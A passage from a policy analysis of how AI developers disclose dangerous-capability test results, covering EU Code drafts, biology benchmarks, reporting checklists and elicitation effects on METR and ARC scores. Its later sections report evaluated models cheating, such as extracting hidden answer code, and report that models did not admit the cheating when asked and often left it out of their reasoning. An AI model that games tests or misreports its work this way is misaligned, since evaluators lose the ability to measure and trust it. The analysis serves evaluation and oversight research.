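| When to publish | Always | Where necessary to enable assessment and mitigation | "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate" |
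| What to publish | Framework and Model Report, or similar documents | Framework and Model Report, or documents summarising the report | Summaries of both |
| Contents named for a model | Results and safeguards, as a suggestion | Methods, results, reasons for release, safeguards | High-level results and safeguards |
| Suggested deadline for a model | Five days after release | None | None |
| Removals for safety | Where publishing would substantially increase systemic risk | Where necessary to prevent substantially increased risk | To avoid undermining safeguards or security |
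| Removals for business reasons | Where the harm is disproportionate to the public benefit | The same | To protect sensitive commercial information |

The March draft called for an account of the developer's methods, detailed enough to show that the testing was rigorous, and a summary of why the developer decided to release the model. The July list includes neither. A summary of a Model Report could still include both, since the full report must contain them, but Measure 10.2 lists only results and safeguards. Larkfield could write that its model outperformed expert virologists and that it had added a classifier, without mentioning the scaffold, the ten tries per question or the argument in the committee.

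The July text requires signatories to protect commercial information, and they also no longer have to weigh this against how much the public would gain from seeing it. Measure 10.2 uses the word "necessary" to limit what a developer must publish, whereas SB 53 applies it to what a developer may remove. Signatories don't have to tell readers what kind of information they removed, although California requires this of developers who redact a document.

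The July wording permits removals that protect safeguards, security or commercial information, but oddly does not mention information that is dangerous in itself, such as the answers to Larkfield's virology questions. The two earlier drafts covered those answers, because publishing them could increase systemic risk. The omission probably does no harm, since nobody needs the answers in a summary, and Samwald and colleagues direct readers to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of reducing risk.

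### Necessary for whom?

A signatory's decision about whether publication is necessary depends largely on whose assessment of risk counts. Publication is hardly ever necessary if only the developer's own assessment counts, since a developer such as Larkfield already knows its results, but it is nearly always necessary if assessment by outsiders counts too, because they have little else to work from.

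The March draft supported the broader reading. It described publication that would "enable" assessment, which makes most sense if someone other than the developer is doing the assessing. It also listed three things publication should improve: public awareness of the risks, society's resilience against them, and their detection. The July text dropped both the verb and the list, so a developer could argue that the drafters meant to narrow the duty.

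The exemptions in Measure 10.2 are a reason to doubt that argument. Samwald and colleagues excuse signatories from publishing a summary for a model at least as safe as a suitable reference model. That exemption would be of little use if developers rarely had to publish anyway. The sensible reading is that a signatory should normally publish a summary for a model that brings new risk, and that "insofar as necessary" limits how much detail the summary includes.

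### What industry objected to

The public can see only part of the debate behind these changes. In the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a feedback form for the first draft, officials asked developers which of 15 topics they would prefer to keep private. The topics included model architecture, training data, computing resources and the testing process. The answers would show what companies most wanted to protect, but officials promised to keep them confidential, so outsiders must rely on the drafters' brief notes and on papers that participants released.

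The German parliament's lobby register includes two industry papers on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Neither names its author, so they are not evidence of what a particular company wanted. Both mix objections to publishing information with objections to giving it to the regulator, and both contain more text about how companies build models than about how they test them for dangerous abilities.

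The *Key opportunities* paper objects to describing how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, and to giving information about "each step or stage" of training, on the grounds that this could disclose trade secrets. That is plausible for an unusual architecture, which rivals would like to copy, but less so for training steps that every developer uses. The December draft called for this documentation so that signatories could give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Officials would have to protect any trade secrets in it, but that isn't a reason to withhold it from them.

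Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The *Summary* paper calls disclosing exact counts disproportionate and says that disclosing them, together with details of training infrastructure and energy use, would create security vulnerabilities, but it does not explain how. The location of a data centre could help a saboteur, but it's hard to see how the number of parameters would help an attacker.

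The paper's proposal to classify models by "bands or categories" instead of precise counts is more useful than its complaint. A range is enough for readers who only want to know roughly how large a model is, but it fails when a rule depends on a threshold that falls inside the range. The same is true of capability scores. If Larkfield reported "50% to 70%", readers could not tell whether the model had beaten the virologists' 52% and so passed the threshold.

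The *Key opportunities* paper says that figures for the computing used to run a model are easy to misinterpret because developers have no standard way to measure it. That is a reason for developers to state how they measured it. The information can matter a good deal for dangerous capability tests, since extra computing is one way to elicit a model's capabilities.

Both papers object to detailed disclosures about training data. The *Summary* paper lists the details of licensing agreements, how data is acquired and processed, and the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires separately. These are commercial secrets of the kind xAI claimed in California. Even a strong case for protecting them has little bearing on whether a developer may withhold the result of a virology test.

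Only the *Summary* paper directly criticizes the public reports. It says the requirements for them are excessive, create security risks and go beyond the AI Act, and that disclosing proprietary information could cause economic damage. It gives no example of a passage in a redacted Model Report that would cause such damage. It also objects to reports "drafted and released every 6 months", which seems to refer to the Framework reviews that the December draft required at that interval. Developers would have sent those reviews to the AI Office, and the draft did not require them to publish any.

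Neither paper says that a capability score, a threshold or a description of a test should stay secret. The drafters may have heard that argument in the workshops or in confidential comments, but their notes instead record complaints that publication was burdensome and had no basis in the Act. The public therefore lost the chance to see the developers' methods and reasons for release, although nobody had openly argued that these were dangerous or valuable secrets.

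Developers also feared that having to give the AI Office a Model Report before release would turn into a system of prior approval. The drafters answered in December that the report was due only when the developer put the model on the market. As a result, officials may first read about a model's dangerous abilities on the day customers get it, although the change had nothing to do with secrecy.

### Access for outside evaluators

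The industry papers also opposed letting outsiders test the models. The December draft would have required developers to bring in qualified assessors before release in some cases, mainly when they couldn't show that their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. After release, developers whose models were not open would have had to give outside researchers "secure and non-restrictive access" and not punish those who acted in good faith. One suggested measure of success was a policy allowing researchers to publish after 60 days' notice.

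The *Key opportunities* paper replied that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), outside research and responsible disclosure. The *Summary* paper warned that mandatory outside assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

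This objection is partly right, because an evaluator who can use a model without safeguards could misuse it or lose control of the account. But that is a reason to choose evaluators carefully and secure their access. Bug bounties would not replace their work, because someone attacking the protected version of Larkfield's model might never discover the 68%.

Samwald and colleagues dropped the word "non-restrictive" and kept most of the substance. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators access to the model's most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories choose the evaluators under criteria they publish, and they need not give this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not delay or block publication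 of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance if publication would materially increase systemic risk.

The public thus has a second source of information. If Larkfield's summary said only that the model did better than experts, an evaluator with access to the unprotected version could measure the model's ability and publish a figure. The Code's examples of reasons for a longer delay do not include commercial sensitivity. The evaluator would learn much less about Larkfield's decision, because Measure 3.5 provides access to models and does not cover committee minutes.

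### Requests from civil society

CDT Europe, a Brussels-based group that works on human rights in technology policy, objected that too little information went beyond the AI Office under the first draft. It wanted developers to share details of design, training, data checks and testing procedures with downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. It argued that these companies can't judge whether a model suits their purpose, or reduce its risks, without knowing how the developer made and tested it.

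This is a good argument when applied to dangerous capability tests. Suppose a company builds a research assistant on Larkfield's model and adds a literature search and repeated attempts. The company may have unknowingly rebuilt much of the scaffold that raised the model's score from 41% to 68%. It would need to know that such tools make a large difference, but it wouldn't need the code or the test questions.

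Sharing with downstream providers is riskier than sharing with a regulator because there may be thousands of them, some may compete with the developer, and an attacker could pose as one. Those risks are reasons to give them conclusions and warnings instead of full test records. CDT Europe did not ask in this passage for the same material to go to the public, so its submission supports wider sharing more than publication.

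CDT Europe also thought the draft gave too much attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models significantly increased these risks, and wanted developers to focus on discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material. That position was reasonable in late 2024, before test results in 2025 led several developers to add safeguards against biological misuse. Outsiders know about those results because the developers disclosed them, which is a reason to publish such results.

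COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns on copyright, found that the rules on training data were weakened in the same way. The December draft would have had developers publish a summary of their internal copyright policy, and the March draft only encouraged them to. The transparency section of the European Commission's third draft likewise only encouraged developers to consider publishing their technical documentation. A developer could hardly claim that a summary of its copyright policy would help an attacker. Since the drafters made publishing that summary optional too, this suggests that they made the March changes more because of doubts about the legal basis than because they feared releasing dangerous information.

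### Rules for sharing test material

The March draft would have required larger signatories to share tools and good practice for evaluation, including elicitation, with others working on safety where this was needed to assess or reduce risk. They would not have had to share the test questions or the model's answers.

The European Commission's third draft of the Code of Practice set limits on the evaluation data that developers could choose to share. They could not share data that somebody could use to train a model for misuse, or so much of a private test that its questions would leak into other models' training data. A model that has seen the questions will score well without having the ability being tested. Developers also had to withhold data where public security or commercial interests outweighed the benefit to safety.

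This rule separates methods from materials, with a different reason for each limit. Larkfield could tell another laboratory how it marked answers and built its scaffold while keeping the 120 questions private. The questions need protection because their value as a measurement depends on models not having seen them. The same is true of a harmless arithmetic test, so the concern is not about trade secrets or information hazards in the usual sense. The final text includes a recital, an introductory statement of principle, in which Samwald and colleagues describe the advantages of sharing evaluation methods.

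### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The March draft had no such exception. The exception might matter if a developer tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with a government and the law forbids the developer to send the details abroad. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for release.

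The report must contain much of what the public summary can omit. Larkfield would have to give all relevant test results and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and the comparison with human experts. It would also have to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk after safeguards, so the AI Office would see both the 68% and the 9%. For each relevant test, it would supply at least five random samples of questions and answers, and more if officials asked. Random selection prevents a developer from picking five that make the test look good.

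Larkfield would also have to justify its decision to release the model, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe the limitations of its safeguards, including the attack they only partly block. It would have to describe in broad terms how it intended to develop the model over the next six months, which is the sort of plan a company hides from rivals.

Measure 7.5 requires more commercially sensitive information, to help the AI Office understand whether a model materially changes the risks society faces. Samwald and colleagues give as examples new scaling laws (relationships that predict how a model improves with more computing or data) that suggest "novel ways of improving model capabilities", the characteristics of new architectures that are much more efficient or capable, and techniques that make it easier to train a model across scattered computers.

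A competitor might pay more for a description of an unusual architecture than for anything else in the report. The report includes it because a cheaper way to build powerful models could let many more people build dangerous ones, and officials who learned of it a year later would have less time to prepare. The *Key opportunities* paper had objected to describing unusual architectures at all. The drafters accepted that the information was valuable but still had it sent to the regulator, asking only for a summary of an architecture's characteristics.

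Measure 10.1 covers the detailed descriptions that officials can request, including the model's architecture, and has signatories keep these records for at least ten years after release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for all general-purpose models and leaves the extra material on models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1. Leaving the most detailed records with the developer until someone needs them reduces what a thief could steal from the AI Office.

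Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. Signatories send Model Reports that aren't already public through a channel the AI Office considers secure enough. The reports could still leak, and a collection of full Model Reports would be a more valuable target than the summaries California receives. But the EU's regulator has the whole document from the start, which California's officials have no specific right to request.

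### How wide is "sensitive commercial information"?

"Sensitive commercial information" in Measure 10.2 is almost certainly wider than "trade secret", because the measure attaches none of the Trade Secrets Directive's three conditions to it. If people in the industry already know which firm Larkfield hired to attack its safeguards, the name is no longer secret enough to be a trade secret, but Larkfield might still call the relationship commercially sensitive.

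The wording also looks deliberate. Both industry papers asked for trade secrets to be protected, but the drafters chose a looser phrase than that legal term. The looseness mattered less in the December and March drafts, because a developer also had to show that its loss was out of proportion to the public's benefit. With that test gone, the phrase is the only basis for separating proper removals from improper ones.

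A developer could now claim that nearly any bad result is commercially sensitive because customers might leave if they read it, but two parts of the text count against this. Signatories must interpret the measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a removal that defeats that aim would be hard to defend. Any summary they publish must also include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. Larkfield could not claim to have described the results if it left out that its model did better than expert virologists.

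Larkfield could probably leave out the exact score, and perhaps the number of tries. Restoring the words about societal benefit would fix most of the problem. Larkfield could still keep its code and contracts private, but it would have to explain why the public should not see a figure that shows whether it kept its own commitment.

### What a missing summary means

A reader who finds no published summary for a model cannot tell why. The developer may not have signed the safety chapter, or it may have decided that publication wasn't necessary or that the model was similarly safe to an older one. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline, so the summary may also still be coming. A signatory that relies on the exemption for similarly safe models must justify this in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

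Published documents are hard to classify too. The measure prescribes no form or title, so a system card that a developer issues to customers worldwide may also be its European summary. If the card is detailed, readers can't tell whether the developer included the detail because of the Code, California's law or its own usual practice.

The AI Office can compare a public summary with the full report and see what the developer removed. It could ask Larkfield why the summary omitted the 68%, and it could use Measure 10.1 to request the records behind that decision. But Measure 10.2 doesn't require officials to compare the two documents or announce what they find, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether anyone has made the comparison.

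## Hazardous test questions in three biology assessments

Under the EU Code, the AI Office would receive at least five random questions from Larkfield's virology test, with answers, while the public might see none. Larkfield could defend withholding the questions from the public in two ways, which people often confuse.

It could say that the questions are an information hazard, or it could cite contamination, which happens when test questions leak into later models' training data. The drafters of the Code also worried about contamination, which spoils even tests whose questions are harmless.

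The distinction affects who may read the questions and how long they should stay secret. If the only concern is contamination, Larkfield can show all 120 questions to a group of outside virologists, provided nobody puts them online, and the concern ends when Larkfield retires the test. If the questions are dangerous, Larkfield has to consider who the virologists are, and the danger remains after the test is retired. When a developer calls its questions "sensitive" without saying why, readers can't tell which reason applies.

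Researchers made different choices about what to disclose in three biology assessments. One group published its questions, another restricts access to them, and a third ran a laboratory trial on tasks harmless enough to describe in detail.

### Publishing questions that sit near the hazard

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, released 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. At the time, developers and governments mostly used private tests that covered a few specific scenarios, and Li and colleagues thought this was holding back research on reducing the risk. They particularly wanted a public way to measure unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge.

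Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose. They reasoned that a model with much of this related knowledge probably has some of the hazardous knowledge too.

Subject experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers also helped the team check that publication complied with American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods.

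Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, about one for every twelve they published. They tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets, and each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous ones, though it comes from only two models, both far weaker than today's.

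On the public biology questions, where guessing would give 25%, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5%, Yi-34B 76.3% and GPT-4, then a leading model, 81.6%. Li and colleagues read low scores as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They were more cautious about high scores, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Li and colleagues took many biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably already trained on, so a model could recognise a fact without understanding it. Releasing the questions added to this contamination by giving later models a second way to learn the answers.

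Contamination makes a developer's model look better on an ordinary benchmark, but more dangerous on a test of dangerous abilities, so a developer has little reason to want it on such a test. The more worrying kind of cheating is training a model to fail the test questions while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact, which a developer could do if it knew the questions.

Li and colleagues' unlearning experiments show why a low score needs checking. Their method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. They did not train on the test questions, and the score on the 122 secret questions also fell, which suggests the model had lost more than the published answers. But when they applied the method to another small model and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A private set can therefore reveal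 that a developer has suppressed only the public answers, but it can't show that the lost knowledge won't return with further training.

### Restricting a test that leaves out the worst material

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, closely resembles Larkfield's invented test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

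The designers restrict access to the questions even though they left out explicitly hazardous material. This weakens the argument that publishing the questions would be dangerous, but doesn't remove it. Several hundred expert answers about failed experiments might together serve as a troubleshooting manual for an amateur with no experienced colleague to ask, even if any one answer would teach them little.

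Contamination seems the stronger reason for this restriction. If it were the only reason, the designers could publish the questions once they retired the test. The risk that the collected questions could serve as a manual would be a reason to withhold some of them even then.

The balance is different for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* also covers. Biosecurity experts chose the test's pathogens for their potential use in biological weapons. Even a single question about how to work with them could be dangerous, and a reader might learn from a list of the chosen techniques where to concentrate.

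Outsiders can't easily compare results on the Virology Capabilities Test if developers use different parts of it. The Beam report states that its results apply only to the text questions and shouldn't be read as a score on the whole test. That statement reveals none of the questions, and without it a reader might compare Beam's score with that of a model that also had to interpret photographs.

### A laboratory trial with nothing dangerous in it

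Both tests measure what a model can answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured whether answers help people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no human guidance beyond safety and AI training.

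Together, the five tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

The other results were less reassuring. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

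So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst risk from leading models, and newer models have come out since.

The experiment's design dealt with the hazard, which left much less to remove at the end. The cells carried no human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus does not cause disease. Materials from successive tasks did not combine into anything dangerous. A participant who completed every task would have learned general techniques and made nothing harmful.

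This let Hong and colleagues publish the tasks, the standard for passing each one, the plan they registered in advance, the statistical plan and their analysis code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. This is a mild conflict of interest, which the paper discloses.

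The paper's list of available data omits the participants' conversations with the models, without explanation. Privacy would be one reason to withhold them, and danger could be another, since models with their classifiers off may have given answers that the public versions would block. A short note would have told readers which reason applied and whether a qualified researcher could ask to see the transcripts.

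Making the tasks harmless also makes them somewhat less realistic. Hong and colleagues simplified the DNA task and supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone. Researchers would learn more about the danger from a more realistic experiment, but they would have to keep more of it secret, and at some point it would become too dangerous to run.

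### What STREAM asks a developer to print

Most developers publish test results in a system card, where they have less room than in a research paper and more temptation to leave things out. STREAM, the reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups. The right-hand column below shows how Larkfield could answer them.

| Group and number of criteria | Examples of what the report must state | What Larkfield could write |
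| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat (3) | The harm in question, the scores that would cause concern, a sample question | An amateur growing a virus; concern begins above the virologists' 52% |
| Construction and marking (9) | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, how far markers agreed | 120 questions; virologists wrote the marking scheme |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, tools and attempts | Safeguards off, a literature search, ten tries |
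| Model's performance (3) | Scores, margins of error, results under other conditions | 68%, against 41% with one try and no scaffold |
| Comparison (5) | Who the human experts were, how testers recruited them, how they scored | Virologists with internet access; median 52% |
| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions, what would overturn them, disagreements | One committee member objected to the launch |

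Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing, and the information has to be in the report itself. A developer that used the Virology Capabilities Test would have to give the experts' scores and qualifications even if the test's designers had already published them. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test.

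Few items in the table require developers to publish test content. The main exception is the sample question, but McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to black out large parts of it as long as the rest shows how complex the task is. Their example removes the organism, the genetic change and about 600 words of laboratory steps. It still shows the structure of the question, the length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test. A reader can tell that the test requires long, technical answers, but not whether the answer that earned high marks was correct.

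A developer loses no marks for omitting hazardous material if its report includes a statement from an independent body that has seen the material. The statement's usefulness depends on its content. For example, readers would learn nothing about the quality of Larkfield's questions from a line confirming that a government institute had received them.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to set the score that would cause concern before running the test. This matters more when the questions are secret. If Larkfield chose its threshold after seeing the 68%, it could dismiss the result by saying the questions were too easy, and nobody outside Larkfield could read them to check that claim.

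### The industry's own guidance

AI companies have published advice on the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends three levels of disclosure. The public should get the research question, a general description of the methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, should also get the detailed methods and the full account of the feared attack. Private test sets should go only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision.

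On two points, this guidance calls for more disclosure than the EU Code requires. It recommends that a public report on a set of test questions include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the virus's name removed. It also recommends publishing models' accuracy and at least a summary of results from private tests. Companies that follow this advice can't easily argue that keeping the questions secret requires keeping the scores secret.

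The guidance is weaker on the reasons for secrecy, because it treats dangerous test sets and merely proprietary ones alike and doesn't discuss contamination. A test that a company paid to develop may well be worth protecting, but the company could let outside virologists read it under a confidentiality agreement without losing anything. It would need to choose the readers of a dangerous test much more carefully.

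The Frontier Model Forum also lets the result affect how much a company publishes. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only the overall level of risk. According to the guidance, some experts want more openness when a company claims a model lacks an ability. Both ideas are sensible for a single report, but across many reports the public would see much more detailed evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Anyone who knew the rule could then take a vague report as a sign of a dangerous model.

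The guidance says that the detailed methods of studies like Hong and colleagues' trial should stay within trusted networks or be kept private. Eleven months later, Hong and colleagues published theirs in full detail, with the Forum among their funders, probably because the tasks were harmless. The modest result may also have helped, and nobody outside the advisory board can know whether it would have approved the paper if 40% of the AI group had succeeded. Registering a trial publicly before it starts partly addresses this, since outsiders then at least know that a result is missing.

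### Nuclear tests and classified answers

With nuclear weapons, the government largely decides what to keep secret, because it classifies much of the relevant knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would share sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). An October 2024 presidential memorandum had called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

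A company can't publish classified questions, and most of its staff may not be allowed to read them. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code overrides these restrictions. The public has to rely on the officials who ran the test and on what they choose to disclose.

Later work by Anthropic and the NNSA suggests a way to reveal a little more, though it tested a safeguard rather than what a model knows. The safeguard is a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a year of NNSA testing had produced a list of warning signs. Anthropic explains that the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so they used the agency's example prompts to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. Officials then checked whether the classifier had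 judged them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier was right 96% of the time.

Like the published WMDP questions, the artificial prompts stand in for material that the testers can't show. Somebody who has seen the secret material still has to judge whether the substitutes resemble it. Li and colleagues could support that judgement with scores on their 122 withheld questions. For nuclear prompts, people who work for the government are best placed to judge the resemblance.

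The 96% figure would mean about a dozen mistakes out of 300 prompts, and missing a weapons query matters much more than flagging a student's homework by accident. Testers can report the two kinds of mistake separately without revealing any prompts. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. That would let more specialists, but not the public, criticise the method.

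### Judging a test without its questions

Outsiders who can't read a test's questions can't tell whether the marking is right, whether the questions are relevant or whether a clever guesser could pass. Li and colleagues similarly complained that private tests limit research. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Lennart Justen, who found that models' scores on several public biology tests, including WMDP's, levelled off well below 100%. This suggests that the tests contain mistakes. When a test is private, only the developer can look for such mistakes.

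A harmless sample question shows the style and rough difficulty of a test, but readers can learn little about 120 questions from one. Larkfield would do better to have an outsider pick several at random from the questions that experts have cleared as harmless, and then publish those. Contamination is a minor worry because Larkfield can drop the published questions from future scores.

Human scores help readers judge how difficult a test is. Experts scored 21.1% on the text part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is good evidence that it requires more than recalling textbook facts. But experts also do badly when questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, so a low score can also mean that the test is faulty. Reporting how far independent experts agreed on the right answers would help distinguish a difficult test from a faulty one without revealing any answers.

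Li and colleagues published the number of questions their test has on each topic, including 240 on virology with both peaceful and harmful uses and 345 on research into viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Such counts let readers check whether a test neglects the feared harm, but not whether any question is good. However, Li and colleagues thought that some areas of biology were too sensitive even to name in a public test.

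None of these, nor publishing every question, would settle whether a high score means real danger. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who didn't. The trial was too small to prove that such scores overstate the danger, but it shows that a test's relevance has to be judged partly by experiment. A virologist reading the test could say whether it covers useful skills, but not how much an amateur would gain from a model that had them.

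Review by specialists whom the developer or government trusts with the full test is the best way to address doubts about its quality, because they can read the questions and check the answers. Ensuring that these reviewers are independent is harder, because few people have the right knowledge. Götting and Justen, who helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP respectively, both sat on the committee that adjudicated in Hong and colleagues' trial. Luca Righetti is a senior author of that trial and a co-author of STREAM. These overlaps are not improper, but reviewers who often work together may miss the same problems, so a published review should include their names and who paid them.

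It should also report what the outside reviewers found. Larkfield could publish a statement that two outside virologists read all 120 questions, disputed the answers to four, and judged that 90 tested skills an amateur would need. Readers would learn much more about the 68% from that than from one blacked-out question, and it wouldn't help anyone grow a virus.

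## Elicitation methods in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Larkfield's model scored 41% in one test and 68% in another. Only the elicitation had changed, so even someone who had read all 120 questions could not tell why the scores differed. Two tests of OpenAI models in 2026 produced bigger gaps. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the testers counted cheating, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

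### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, reports a model's ability at software work as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't describe how long the model itself can keep running.

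In June, METR (2026) tested Sol on its usual set of tasks. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

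| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

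Each way of scoring a cheating run depends on a guess about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting the run as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task but found a shortcut first, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. However, a reader worried about cyberattacks might reasonably see skill at exploiting test software as a warning in itself.

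A report that gave only the 11.3-hour estimate would have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, by Transformer's comparison. Adding the confidence interval would not have helped much. Confidence intervals cover chance variation between tasks and runs but not the tester's choice of method, so this one stops at 40 hours even though another scoring rule produces 270.

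METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. Two testers with the same tasks and scoring rule could therefore measure different time horizons for the same model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has the same problem. Every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder. These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI has staff read transcripts before it publishes a capability score. Readers therefore need to know how a tester looked for cheating as well as how it scored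 the cheating it found.

OpenAI also reviewed METR's post for confidentiality. It had given METR non-public information under a non-disclosure agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the post as formal oversight. The three estimates and the reasons for doubting them passed this review, which is decent evidence that a developer can allow such details to be published without revealing a secret.

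METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but readers have less evidence for checking this conclusion. METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal it must work out for itself, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. The test does not measure danger, and a model with a perfect score might be no use to someone trying to grow a virus. It matters here because ARC Prize, which runs it, published unusually detailed information about the effect of changing the scaffold.

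ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort with the standard scaffold, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. A second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting, for about $19,000 instead of $26,000. At that same setting, Astra scored only 54.8% with the standard scaffold. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", so the scaffold affected its score far more than reasoning effort did.

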